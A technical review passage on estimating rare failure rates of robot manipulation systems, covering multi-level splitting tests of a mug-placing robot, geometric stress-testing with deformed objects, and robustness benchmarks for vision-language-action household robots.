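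If all of this is in order, the estimate converges to the failure rate over the collected samples. The rate in the world can be much higher. Suppose that one mug in 3,300, or 0.03%, is of a kind the robot always fails on. A random collection of 10,000 mugs has about a 5% chance of containing none of that kind. The computed rate could then be 10⁻⁸ when the real one is at least 3 × 10⁻⁴. Closing this gap requires more mugs, however much computing is done. A collection from a single shop would be worse than a random one. Gao accepts that the failure rate is meaningful only if the input distribution matches the real world.

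### An experiment with handwritten digits

Gao tried the method on a network that reads handwritten digits before applying it to kPAM's mug detector. The collection was 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of single digits. The continuous part x was a disturbance that could change each pixel by at most ρ. The risk was the network's highest score for a wrong digit minus its score for the right one, so a positive risk means the network misread the digit. For example, if a disturbed 4 scores 4.0 as a "4" and its highest wrong score is 4.2 as a "9", the risk is 0.2.

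The network was trained on disturbed images and was correct on all 10,000 images when they were undisturbed, so failures were rare. Gao varied ρ to set failure rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. He compared the graph with a baseline that picked images at random, and gave both the same number of network evaluations. The graph's features came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them.

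The graph search found more of the images that some disturbance could turn into failures. Its estimates of the failure rate also varied less between runs, and the baseline's variance was about 2 to 6.5 times as large in every setting Gao plotted. At a ratio of 4, the baseline would need about four times as much computing for the same precision.

Each variance came from only ten runs. Even if the two methods were equally precise, such a comparison would give a ratio above 3.2 about one time in 20, so a single ratio is weak evidence. The graph did better in every setting, which is more convincing. Its gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from splitting over plain sampling at these failure rates. Digits may also be an easy case, because most of the 10,000 images have close matches written in nearly the same style, whereas a few hundred scanned mugs would differ much more from one another.

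### Failures that a generator makes up

A *generative model* is another way to get a continuous domain. It is a network G, trained on collected images or shapes, that turns a vector z of random numbers into a new image or shape, y = G(z). The tester can then run multi-level splitting on x and z without needing a graph. The model can also produce as many new samples as the tester wants.

A generator can be unsuitable for testing even if most of its output looks realistic. Suppose one generated mug in 1,000 is a misshapen lump, and the detector fails on half the lumps but on only one realistic mug in a million. The detector's failure rate over all the generated mugs is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, some 500 times the rate for realistic ones, and 99.8% of the failures are lumps. Searching for failures makes this worse because it favors inputs where the generator does badly. Gao found that when he moved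 z in a straight line between the vectors of two realistic images, the image halfway could be unrealistic.

He tested two versions of this approach on the digits. In the first, a generative adversarial network produced an image of a specified digit, and that digit counted as the right answer. Almost all the failures the search found were unrealistic images. This is a serious problem for the score too, because an image that nobody can read has no right answer, so the output of the network being tested can't be counted as wrong.

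A network of this type trains together with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In the second version, Gao included the discriminator's score in the prior distribution to steer the search toward images that looked real. This roughly doubled the computing time. He then picked 20 failures at random and asked 34 people to label each as "Real", "Fake" or "Unknown". They judged about a third to a half of the images to be real.

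The second version also gave much higher failure rates than the collected images did, by a factor that Gao plotted on a scale up to 90. He attributes the difference to unrealistic images. Unrealistic images can't easily explain all of it, because if a third to a half of the failures are realistic, removing the rest lowers the rate only by a factor of two or three. Part of the difference may come from the collection, in which the network classified every undisturbed image correctly. A generator can draw a clear 4 that the network misclassifies before any disturbance, which would be a genuine failure that the collection leaves out.

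Generative models have improved greatly since 2021, and testers have found safer uses for them. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to edit real camera images, for instance to show a changed environment. They then predict how well the robot's policy would do there from how unusual the edited images are for that policy. They checked these predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots, under twelve altered conditions. On average, the predicted success rates were within 0.19 of the real ones. This is accurate enough to choose which conditions to collect more training data for, but far too coarse to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000.

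### Bending one object until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from one object that the robot handles well and deform it in simulation until the robot fails. They call the resulting shapes CrashShapes. This method needs no collection or generator of finished shapes.

The object is a mesh, a closed surface made of small triangles. If the search could move every corner of every triangle separately, it would soon crumple the surface and have the same trouble as a search over random grids. Goel and colleagues therefore let the search move only a few *handle points* and keep some *anchor points* fixed. A solver works out the rest of the surface.

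1. It gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that prescribes how the triangle should turn and stretch.
2. It finds the positions of the corners that match these prescriptions as closely as possible while the anchor points stay in place.
3. It adjusts the matrices and repeats the second step until the handle points are close to where the search wants them.

Neighbouring triangles share corners, so pulling one handle point smoothly deforms the surface around it. Each handle point has three coordinates, so a search with five handle points varies 15 numbers. For this one object, the tester has the kind of continuous shape domain that Gao could not define for all mugs.

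The team chooses the handle points by giving GPT-4o four views of the object with about 25 numbered candidate points. The model proposes groups of points, then ranks the groups by how plausible the deformed objects would be and how likely they are to make the robot fail. For a bowl, it proposed widening or narrowing the rim and changing the side profile and depth. Its proposals were less reliable for manufactured parts such as USB connectors, so people can also pick the points by hand.

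In each round, the simulator runs the policy on many deformed versions of the object, from random starting poses. The search keeps the versions with the lowest success, changes some of their handle points and tries again. The tester can also limit the average distance the handle points move. If four points move 2, 4, 4 and 6 mm, the average is 4 mm, so the program scales all the movements by ¾ to meet a 3 mm limit. One point can still move 12 mm under this limit if the other three stay still.

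The table shows how far the success rate fell on the worst shape found, as a percentage of the success rate on the original object. For example, a fall of 76% would take a policy's success rate from 80% to 19%.

| Task | Points chosen by GPT-4o | Points chosen by hand | With a limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
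| Inserting a plug, policy uses the state | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, policy uses 3D points | 78% | 72% | 43% |

The last column uses GPT-4o's points for grasping and hand-picked ones for the other tasks. The search contributed less than it appears from these numbers. In the grasping task, moving GPT-4o's points at random already caused a fall of 65%, and the search increased it to 76%. The policies were evidently so sensitive to shape that trying many random variants was enough to cause most of the fall.

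A simulator can model contact incorrectly, so the team printed some of the shapes and tested them on real arms. Success at inserting a USB plug fell from 90% to 22.5% with one deformed plug and to 55% with another, in 40 trials each. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, in 20 trials each. Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large.

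The deformed plugs would be an unfair test if they no longer fitted the socket. But after Goel and colleagues trained the policy further on each deformed plug in simulation, it inserted the real ones in 90% and 82.5% of trials, and did about as well as before with the original plug. The task was therefore possible, and the first policy had failed at something it could have learned.

### Keeping the shapes realistic

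Smooth deformation keeps the surface in one piece, but it can still produce a shape that nobody would make. The method that Goel and colleagues adapted had a second stage, in which a generative image model was meant to make the deformed object look more natural. They compared results with and without this stage on 15 varied objects and could hardly see a difference. On a USB plug, the image model badly distorted the connector, although anchor points were supposed to hold it in place. The distance between the connector's original and deformed surfaces was about 64 times as large as it was without the model. The team thinks plugs were rare in the model's training data. They left the second stage out, which also cut the time per deformation from ten minutes to 22 seconds.

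Divyam Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), brings a generative model back in a more limited role. The original search takes hours per object. CrashGen, a model trained on the results of earlier searches, takes seconds to propose how a new object's handle points should move. The fixed solver then computes the shape, so a bad proposal may be useless, but it can't produce an arbitrary lump, as a model that generates the whole shape can. In simulation, CrashGen found variants that caused failures for over 80% of the objects it had not seen in training.

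Other recent work keeps shapes realistic by preserving their functional parts. *ShapeGen* (2026) warps objects of one category into each other so that their functional parts correspond. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) leaves the functional surfaces unchanged and varies the rest of the object. It compares this with stretching the object along its axes and with using a small library of similar models from the web. All three methods did almost equally well at picking objects up, but the choice of method mattered more in tasks where shapes have to fit together.

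Both methods produce training data, but testers could use the same rule. If a deformation closes the hole in a mug's handle, no robot can hang the mug on a peg, so the failure is not evidence about the policy. Someone has to specify the task before testers can apply the rule, because a handle is a working part when the mug goes on a rack and an obstacle when it goes in a box.

Automatic checks can remove impossible scenes but not strange ones. The 8,000 altered scenes in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, all passed checks that the objects were stable, supported and visible. The paper warns that this doesn't establish that the scenes look natural to people, and a human review of whether the tasks remain feasible was still incomplete. As Gao's 34 volunteers showed, such a review can change how we read a result.

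A search for CrashShapes also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how common the shapes it finds are among real screwdrivers. One could combine it with Gao's method by collecting real screwdrivers as y and adding the movements of their handle points to x. The failure rate would then also cover shapes close to the collected ones, but it would depend on a prior distribution for the deformations, which someone would have to justify by measuring how real screwdrivers differ. At 22 seconds per deformation, the 81,000 runs of the earlier example would take about three weeks on one graphics card if each run needed a new shape.

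## The failure rate of a mug-placing robot

Gao then tested kPAM, which places mugs by their keypoints, to estimate how often the full process from camera image to placed mug fails. Every simulated scene uses the same mug shape, a simple mesh with 80 vertices, because collecting enough real mugs was more engineering work than he could take on. The test varies the mug's texture, size, pose and surroundings.

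### One mug with a thousand textures

The textures are 1,000 MNIST digits wrapped around the mug, so a mug might have a large handwritten 4 on its side. They stand in for the real mug textures that a company would have to collect. The mug always lies on the table, so four numbers describe its pose: two for its position, one for the direction of its axis and one for how far it has rolled. Its size, the light and the camera's pose also vary.

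Most random camera poses would leave the mug out of view, so Gao samples the mug's pose first and then the camera's position. He then aims the camera at a random point on the table near the mug and rotates it about its line of sight. The risk is the distance between the detected keypoint and the true one, which the program can calculate because it placed the mug.

Splitting needs a great many images, and its random walk keeps changing the texture. Standard renderers are slow at this because they do a lot of preparation for each new texture, so Gao wrote a simpler one that keeps all the textures in memory and produces over 600 images per second. He also replaced kPAM's detector with a smaller network that outputs coordinates directly instead of heatmaps. This raised the detector's speed from about 50 to 800 images per second but increased its average error from 0.4 cm to 1.3 cm, so the test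 measures a less accurate detector than the one on the robot.

### How often the detector is 4 cm off

Gao estimated the failure rate by plain sampling, by splitting with the graph, and by splitting with textures picked at random. The ± values give the spread over ten runs.

| Error that counts as failure | Plain sampling | Splitting, graph | Splitting, random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cm | 2.62 × 10⁻⁴ | (2.54 ± 0.23) × 10⁻⁴ | (2.68 ± 0.19) × 10⁻⁴ |
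| 4.0 cm | 6.56 × 10⁻⁵ | (6.71 ± 0.93) × 10⁻⁵ | (6.84 ± 1.34) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 cm | no result | (1.21 ± 0.23) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.58 ± 0.60) × 10⁻⁵ |

Plain sampling ran until it had found 100 failures. At 4 cm, this takes 100 / (6.56 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.5 million images. Rendering and checking them one after the other would take about 75 minutes at the speeds Gao reports, so plain sampling was practical here and provides a check on splitting. The two estimates at 4 cm differ by 2%, well within plain sampling's standard error of about 10% with 100 failures. At 4.5 cm, plain sampling would need over 8 million images. With the robot's original detector, detection alone would take more than eight hours for the 4 cm run.

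The graph helped most when failures were rare. With a threshold of 4.5 cm, the variance with random textures was about seven times the variance with the graph. It was twice as large at 4 cm and slightly smaller at 3.5 cm. With ten runs each, only the sevenfold difference is good evidence that the graph reduces variance. At the larger thresholds, using the graph also turned up about ten times as many textures that could cause a failure.

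These failures require a particular combination of texture and scene. Each texture has a probability of 1/1,000, so a texture that always caused a failure would by itself produce a failure rate of 10⁻³, about 15 times the estimate at 4 cm. By the same arithmetic, no single texture causes a failure in more than about 6.7% of scenes.

### Splitting the robot at its keypoints

The robot can fail to place the mug correctly even if the detector rarely fails, because it also has to plan a path to the mug, choose a grasp and plan a path to the target. We can include these steps by treating the whole system as a black box. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did this for a self-driving car in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, using the time to collision to measure risk. A car that comes within two seconds of a crash is closer to failure than one that stays ten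 seconds away, so splitting can use thresholds on this time as intermediate levels.

kPAM's motion planner either finds a path or doesn't. Gao saw no good way to express how close a successful plan came to failing, so splitting can't be used on the whole robot. Instead, he divided the system at the keypoints, where the neural network's work ends. Let W be the event that perception works, meaning that the keypoint error is at most 4 cm. The failure rate of the whole system is then

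P(fail) = P(fail | W) P(W) + P(fail | not W) P(not W).

Both P(W) and P(fail | not W) are at most 1, so

P(fail) ≤ P(fail | W) + P(not W).

The last term, 6.71 × 10⁻⁵, is the detector's failure rate. Adding it counts every perception failure as a robot failure, which makes the bound pessimistic by at most that amount.

To estimate P(fail | W), Gao needed many sets of keypoints with realistic errors of up to 4 cm. He could have rendered an image for each set, but training a small generative network on the detector's errors took less computation. The network takes the mug's pose and size and some random numbers, and outputs a plausible error. These errors are easy to check, unlike the generated digits in his earlier experiment, because each one is a displacement in space.

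The planner then received the true keypoints plus these errors. A run failed if the planner found no path or if the mug's keypoint ended up more than 4 cm from its goal. Gao again sampled until he had 100 failures, which took about 13,500 runs. The failure rate was 0.00742, or about one run in 135.

With perfect keypoints, the failure rate was 0.00678, compared with 0.00742 when a generative network modeled the keypoint errors. Gao takes this as a sign that ignoring keypoint errors underestimates the failure rate. However, each estimate has a standard error of about 10%, so chance could easily explain the difference. Two simpler error models based on normal distributions gave rates of 0.00729 and 0.00717, which are also indistinguishable from 0.00742.

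Keypoint errors should matter little here. If the robot carries out the planned movement exactly, a 3 cm error in a keypoint leaves it 3 cm from its goal, which still counts as a success. Most of the failures must therefore come from planning and grasping. The bound on the whole system's failure rate is 0.00742 + 0.0000671, or about 0.75%, and perception contributes less than a hundredth of it.

### What a retry is worth

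The obvious remedy for a planning failure is to try again. Gao found that one retry cut the rate of planning and execution failures by a factor of 17, and that three retries cut it to 3.52 × 10⁻⁵. The last column shows the rate we would expect if each attempt failed independently.

| Retries allowed | Simulated failure rate | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.42 × 10⁻³ | 7.42 × 10⁻³ |
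| 1 | about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 3.52 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

After one failure, the retry also failed about 6% of the time, eight times the rate for first attempts. If the attempts had been independent, one retry would have reduced the failure rate 135-fold. After two failures, each further attempt failed about 28% of the time on average. Some scenes are evidently harder than others, and the robot retries mostly in the hard ones. One likely cause is the planner's optimiser, which can get stuck after a bad first guess, as in Gao's hardware tests with completed shapes.

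A simple mixture of hard and ordinary scenes reproduces all three simulated failure rates. In this mixture, about one scene in 220 is hard, and each attempt fails 30% of the time in hard scenes and 0.6% of the time in the others. If this is right, further retries would keep helping. But the rates are also consistent with up to 3.5 scenes in 100,000 in which every attempt fails, for instance because no collision-free path exists. With that many such scenes, a fourth retry would gain nothing. To tell these cases apart, an engineer would have to look at the scenes in which all four attempts failed.

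With three retries, the bound for the whole system becomes

3.52 × 10⁻⁵ + 6.71 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁴,

or one failure in 10,000. Perception now accounts for about two thirds of it, so a better detector would help more than a better planner.

This calculation assumes that the robot notices each failure and can start again. That is reasonable when the planner finds no path, because the robot hasn't moved. If the robot puts the mug down 5 cm from the goal, it has to look again to notice the error, and if it has knocked the mug off the table, retrying won't help. Gao's failure rate combines missing paths with misplaced mugs, so we can't tell how many of the failures a real robot could retry.

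### One in 10,000 in simulation, one in 100 in the laboratory

Gao estimates that the real system fails about 1% of the time on tens of objects, and considers this too high for large-scale use. The real robot didn't have three retries, so its failure rate should be compared with the simulated rate for a single attempt, 0.75%. The real failures were different from the simulated ones, even though the two rates are similar.

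In one of the 38 hardware trials with mugs lying on their sides, the detector confused the top of a mug with its base. That error is as large as the mug is tall, so it would count as a perception failure in the simulation. At the simulated rate of 6.71 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of seeing even one perception failure in 38 trials would be about 1 in 400. The real rate is therefore probably much higher, even though the robot's detector was more accurate than the one in the simulation.

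The mug in that trial was unusually small, and its handle was hidden from the camera. The simulation varies the mug's size and how far it has rolled, but it uses a single mesh, so it can't represent mugs whose two ends are harder to tell apart. Goel and colleagues found that changes in shape alone can make manipulation policies fail, so fixing the shape may well have removed an important source of failures.

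The gripper was another source of error in the laboratory because it often moved the object as it closed. Gao describes no simulation of the forces between gripper and mug, so the simulation probably omits this error as well. A tolerance of 4 cm also hides errors that matter in harder tasks. The real robot needed a total accuracy of 1 to 1.5 cm to hang a small mug on a rack. The simulated detector was off by 1.3 cm on average, but under the 4 cm tolerance it counts as working in almost every image.

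The figure of 10⁻⁴ is therefore an estimate for a simplified robot that places one shape of mug, with digits printed on it, in simply rendered scenes, to within 4 cm and with three retries. Gao lists the unrealistic renderer, the fixed shape and the borrowed textures as limitations. Within these conditions, the test shows that engineers should improve the planner first if the robot gets only one attempt, and the detector first if it gets three retries. They can also repeat the test after each change to check whether the robot has become worse.

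Real trials can't easily confirm a rate this low. Ruling out failure rates above 10⁻⁴ at the 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial per minute, the robot would have to run nonstop for three weeks. Manipulation researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 trials to report a single success rate, but the margin of error can still be as large as ten percentage points either way.

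Combining real and simulated trials helps somewhat. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) simulate many scenes and run a random few of them on the real robot too. They then correct the simulated average by the mean difference between the paired results. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 0.75%, and in 60 paired trials the robot fails once while the simulation always succeeds. The correction adds 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points, raising the estimate to 2.4%.

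In the experiments, a robot put toy kitchen items on a plate or in a box and received a score between 0 and 1. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for a policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over a quarter, but the interval is still too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10⁻⁴. In another test, the simulated scores were practically uncorrelated with the real ones, and the extra simulations brought no benefit.

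### Errors that bypass the keypoints

Gao could test kPAM's detector and planner separately because they are connected by a few numbers with a clear meaning. An engineer who replaces the planner doesn't have to repeat the detector test on 1.5 million images. If the detector is replaced, the old planning results remain useful as long as the new detector makes similar errors. A system that turns images directly into movements can't be split this way.

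However, the estimate of P(fail | W) is right only if the keypoints contain all the information that affects the second half. In the real kPAM, the grasp planner also uses the camera's depth measurements. Suppose a shiny mug disturbs these measurements but not the keypoints. The detector passes its test and the planner passes its test with simulated keypoints, but the robot still misses the mug. The inequality still holds, but Gao's estimate of P(fail | W) is too low.

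Errors that persist from one attempt to the next cause a similar problem. Gao's model of the keypoint errors depends on the mug's pose and size but averages over its texture. A real mug's texture stays the same through all the retries, and a network that receives the same image again returns the same wrong keypoint. If the simulation draws a new error for each attempt, it makes retries look more useful than they are. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which also models perception separately, explicitly makes a comparable assumption, that the distribution of state estimates depends only on the current state and the current environment condition.

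Researchers using newer methods are more careful about what crosses the dividing point between perception and control. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle, so the controller receives only "detected" or "not detected" from the network. They built their model of the detector in three steps.

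1. They divide the states of the car, such as its distance from the obstacle, into bins.
2. For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection. For 95% confidence over 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75%.
3. They widen each interval, because the probability also changes within a bin. A curve fitted to all the data shows by how much.

A program then calculates the range of crash probabilities that these intervals allow. In a test with a synthetic detector, this range contained the true value for every bin width tested. Without the third step, it contained the true value only when the bins were very narrow. The guarantee requires the fitted curve to change at least as much within each bin as the true probability does.

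Gao used single estimates where Cleaveland and colleagues use intervals. His estimate of the planning failure rate, based on 100 failures, is 0.00742, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.0087. The difference is small compared with the effect of the missing shapes, but a certificate would have to include it.

We can also assume the worst errors instead of assigning probabilities to individual errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a controller stays safe for a limited time under the most harmful sequence of perception errors and disturbances within given bounds. For the mug robot, the planner and gripper would have to succeed for every keypoint error up to 4 cm. Proving this would make P(fail | W) zero, leaving only the detector's failure rate. But the proof would need a mathematical model of how the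 mug moves when the gripper closes on it, and bounds on the depth errors that reach the grasp planner.

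## Household robots that act from camera images

Many newer household robots have nothing like kPAM's keypoints between perception and control. One large network takes the camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs the movements, so nobody writes down x_world. Control engineers call this output feedback because the controller acts on sensor measurements rather than on the state. Tedrake listed output feedback in 2019 among the things a manipulation policy would need.

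### Training on demonstrations

Researchers call such a network a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence built to clean kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. Most of the robot data come from people who operate robots by remote control. Each training example has three parts:

- an observation o, which holds the camera images and the robot's own joint positions;
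- an instruction ℓ;
- the actions a that the operator took next.

Training adjusts the network to make the operators' actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings.

This formula contains neither the cost c(x, u) nor the dynamics f(x, u), so it doesn't need x_world. "Clean" means whatever the operators did when told to clean. If they always left the bread knife on the worktop, the policy will learn to leave it there too.

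π0.5 starts from a network that has already learned to connect images and text from web data. When the robot runs, the network first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses actions for it:

π(a, subtask | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, subtask) × π(subtask | o, ℓ).

The second step outputs one second of movement at a time, as 50 sets of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.

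Often several movements would be equally good. If half the operators passed a jug on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would steer into the jug. π0.5 therefore uses *flow matching*, which produces one of the possible movements instead of their average. During training, the software mixes a recorded action with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise minus the action. For an action of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, it should predict −1.2. At run time the robot starts from noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference ten times. If the network predicts −1.2 each time, −0.4 becomes 0.8. Different starting noise can lead to a different movement, so the side on which the arm passes the jug may vary between runs.

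π0.5's commands go straight to simple motor controllers, without trajectory planning or collision detection. kPAM-SC kept the robot still when its planner found no safe path. π0.5 has no such step to stop the robot, so it avoids a glass only to the extent that it learned to from its training data.

### What the image leaves out

A photograph of a closed drawer isn't a state by our definition, because pulling the handle may reveal spoons or nothing. Two kitchens that differ only in the contents of the drawer produce the same observation, so the policy's action probabilities are the same in both.

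Black and colleagues mention a case in which the robot's arm hides the spill it should wipe, so the current image doesn't show whether the cloth has removed anything. In other cases the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, which they attribute to the subtask step being easily distracted. A policy without memory is also prone to such loops because, after the robot closes an empty drawer, the kitchen looks exactly as it did before the robot opened it.

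One remedy is to supply earlier images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that receives up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart. These frames can show a spill that the arm covered two seconds ago, but not the inside of a cupboard that the robot checked a minute ago. The step that writes subtasks can also receive a list of earlier subtasks, which would record that the robot opened the cupboard but not what was in it. The model takes its video memory from a system that Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026. That system also has a long-term memory meant for tasks of more than ten minutes.

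In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) argue that the data needed to train on whole histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. They instead keep an explicit record of whether each fact, such as "this drawer is empty", is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. The software stores each fact as two yes/no entries, "known to be empty" and "known not to be empty", and the fact is unknown if both are "no". A pretrained vision-language model fills in the entries from images.

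Suppose the robot has to clear a closed drawer. The goal is to *know* that the drawer is empty, so the planner can't report success before the robot has looked. Nebel and colleagues' planner reported unexplored rooms as tidy and needed an extra rule to prevent this. The planner first assumes the most convenient outcome, that the robot will open the drawer and find nothing. If the robot finds a blue block, the planner adds the block to its list and makes a new plan to move it to a bin. The same method can have a robot look into cups from above or weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones.

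The drawback is that people again have to choose the variables. The planner also assumes that observations are correct and that facts stay true unless the robot changes them. If someone puts a spoon in the drawer after the inspection, the record is wrong. The robot also can't search for an object in places it has no entry for.

For a tester, hidden contents are therefore part of the situation x, even if no camera shows them. One useful test is to run the policy twice from the same first image, once with the drawer full and once with it empty. Apart from randomness in the policy, the two runs should differ only after the drawer opens.

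### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The tasks were to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials per task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. They report consistent success on a variety of tasks in each home.

The score measures how much of the task the robot completes. In the dishes task, the robot gets a point for each of four dishes it picks up and another for each one it places in the sink. A robot that puts away three dishes and drops the fourth on the way scores 7 out of 8, or 88%, whether or not the dish breaks. The team also removed trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. Removing these trials may do little harm when comparing two policies, but it would make an estimate of the failure rate too low.

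Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025) gives success rates for versions of the model trained without some of the data. The robot had to move the object named in the instruction into a drawer. The new kinds of object included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles.

| Training data | Success, familiar kinds of object | Success, new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
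| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Comparing scores within each column is more informative than comparing them across columns, because the two tests used different objects and tasks. The full model's higher score with new objects therefore doesn't mean that novelty helps. Web data mattered only for new kinds of object, while data from other robots mattered in both tests. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing housework, about 400 hours in some 100 homes.

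Black and colleagues also trained versions of their model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes. Each version got the same number of distinct training samples, so only the variety of homes changed. In mock kitchens and bedrooms, performance generally improved with more homes. The 104-home version did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves, so the unfamiliarity of the rooms no longer explained most of its remaining mistakes on these tasks.

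This comparison is fairly coarse, since the standard evaluation had only 40 runs per policy. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two such averages has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The result also depended on the other data sources, since even training on the test rooms gave much worse performance without them.

In 2019 Tedrake hypothesized that a robot needs only a "sufficiently rich sandbox" before deployment and continual improvement from a whole fleet's experience afterward. The 104 locations are some evidence for the first half. π0.7 is relevant to the second half because its training data include recordings of earlier models, including their failures, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. It did worse on every task in the comparison when trained without these recordings.

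### New homes and new tasks in 2026

π0.7, released in April 2026, is the latest named model in Physical Intelligence's list of releases. Ai and colleagues tested it in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It followed considerably more of them correctly than its predecessors did.

Robots handle a new home more easily than a new task. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), Ai and colleagues write that success rates often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data and range from 60 to 80% for unseen tasks, or for tasks that particular robot has never done. When they asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

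The team then searched at length for where the model had learned about air fryers. They found two of their own recordings in which a robot closes one, and some related data in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues count this as a limitation of their experiments, because with so much data it is hard to determine which tasks are truly "unseen". Anyone who wants to measure a model's performance outside its training data has the same difficulty.

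π0.7 also gives a new answer to Tedrake's question of how to specify a goal. Besides the instruction, it can receive an image of how the scene should look a little later, which a second network generates from the current view and the subtask. This was critical when the instruction went against habit. In the training data, food went from the fridge to the microwave and never back, and when the researchers asked for the reverse, the model needed the goal images to do it. Such an image contains much that a few words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the fridge door. But it can't show what should be behind the door once it is shut.

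### Naming factors and varying them

Without variables that describe the kitchen, a tester can't search over their values. Testers usually list *factors* that might matter instead, such as the lighting, and change them one at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) does this for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of these tasks, each assigned to one of seven factors. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official procedure is to train a policy only on the unaltered tasks and run it once on each variant.

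The testers thereby write down part of the x_world that the policy's builders left out. Some factors, such as camera position, are numbers with a range. Others, such as surface textures and reworded instructions, are closer to Gao's collections of samples.

The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better policies in the original study, with MCF-Proto, which *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduced.

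| What changes | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 1,599 | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background and textures | 1,076 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2% | 82.1% |

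Both policies handle new backgrounds and lighting much better than a new camera position or starting pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this pattern even more clearly. Its policy, w²VLA, lost at most 1.6 percentage points from changes in lighting, background or noise, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* attributes this to policies that express their movements in coordinates fixed to the room or the robot's base, as many do. The coordinates for reaching the same mug then change when the robot starts elsewhere, and moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to them. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements in a local frame that it infers from the observation. This is similar to the relative encodings of joint readings, which helped after a table or rail had moved.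 MCF-Proto still fails in 30% of the camera variants.

*ΔWAM* (2026) has a success rate of 96.2% with new starting poses, so sensitivity to starting pose is not inherent in acting from images. But its success rate falls to 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new object layout, which a household robot will meet every day.

### One policy, several totals

*LIBERO-Plus* reports an overall success rate of 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* lists the same policy at 71.4%. The first figure weights each factor by its number of variants, and the second equals the plain average of the seven factors' rates. Neither weighting reflects how often each factor changes in a real kitchen. If a robot's cameras and starting pose never change, only the other five factors matter, and their weighted average is 81%. The weighted average for camera and starting-pose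 changes alone is 44%.

Such totals therefore contain a prior distribution, though hardly anyone chose it for that purpose. They also need checking. *ΔWAM* reports a total of 87.8%, but with the variant counts in the table, its rates for the individual factors give at most 83.4%, even assuming it passed every noise test. The paper may have used a different mix of variants to compute the total.

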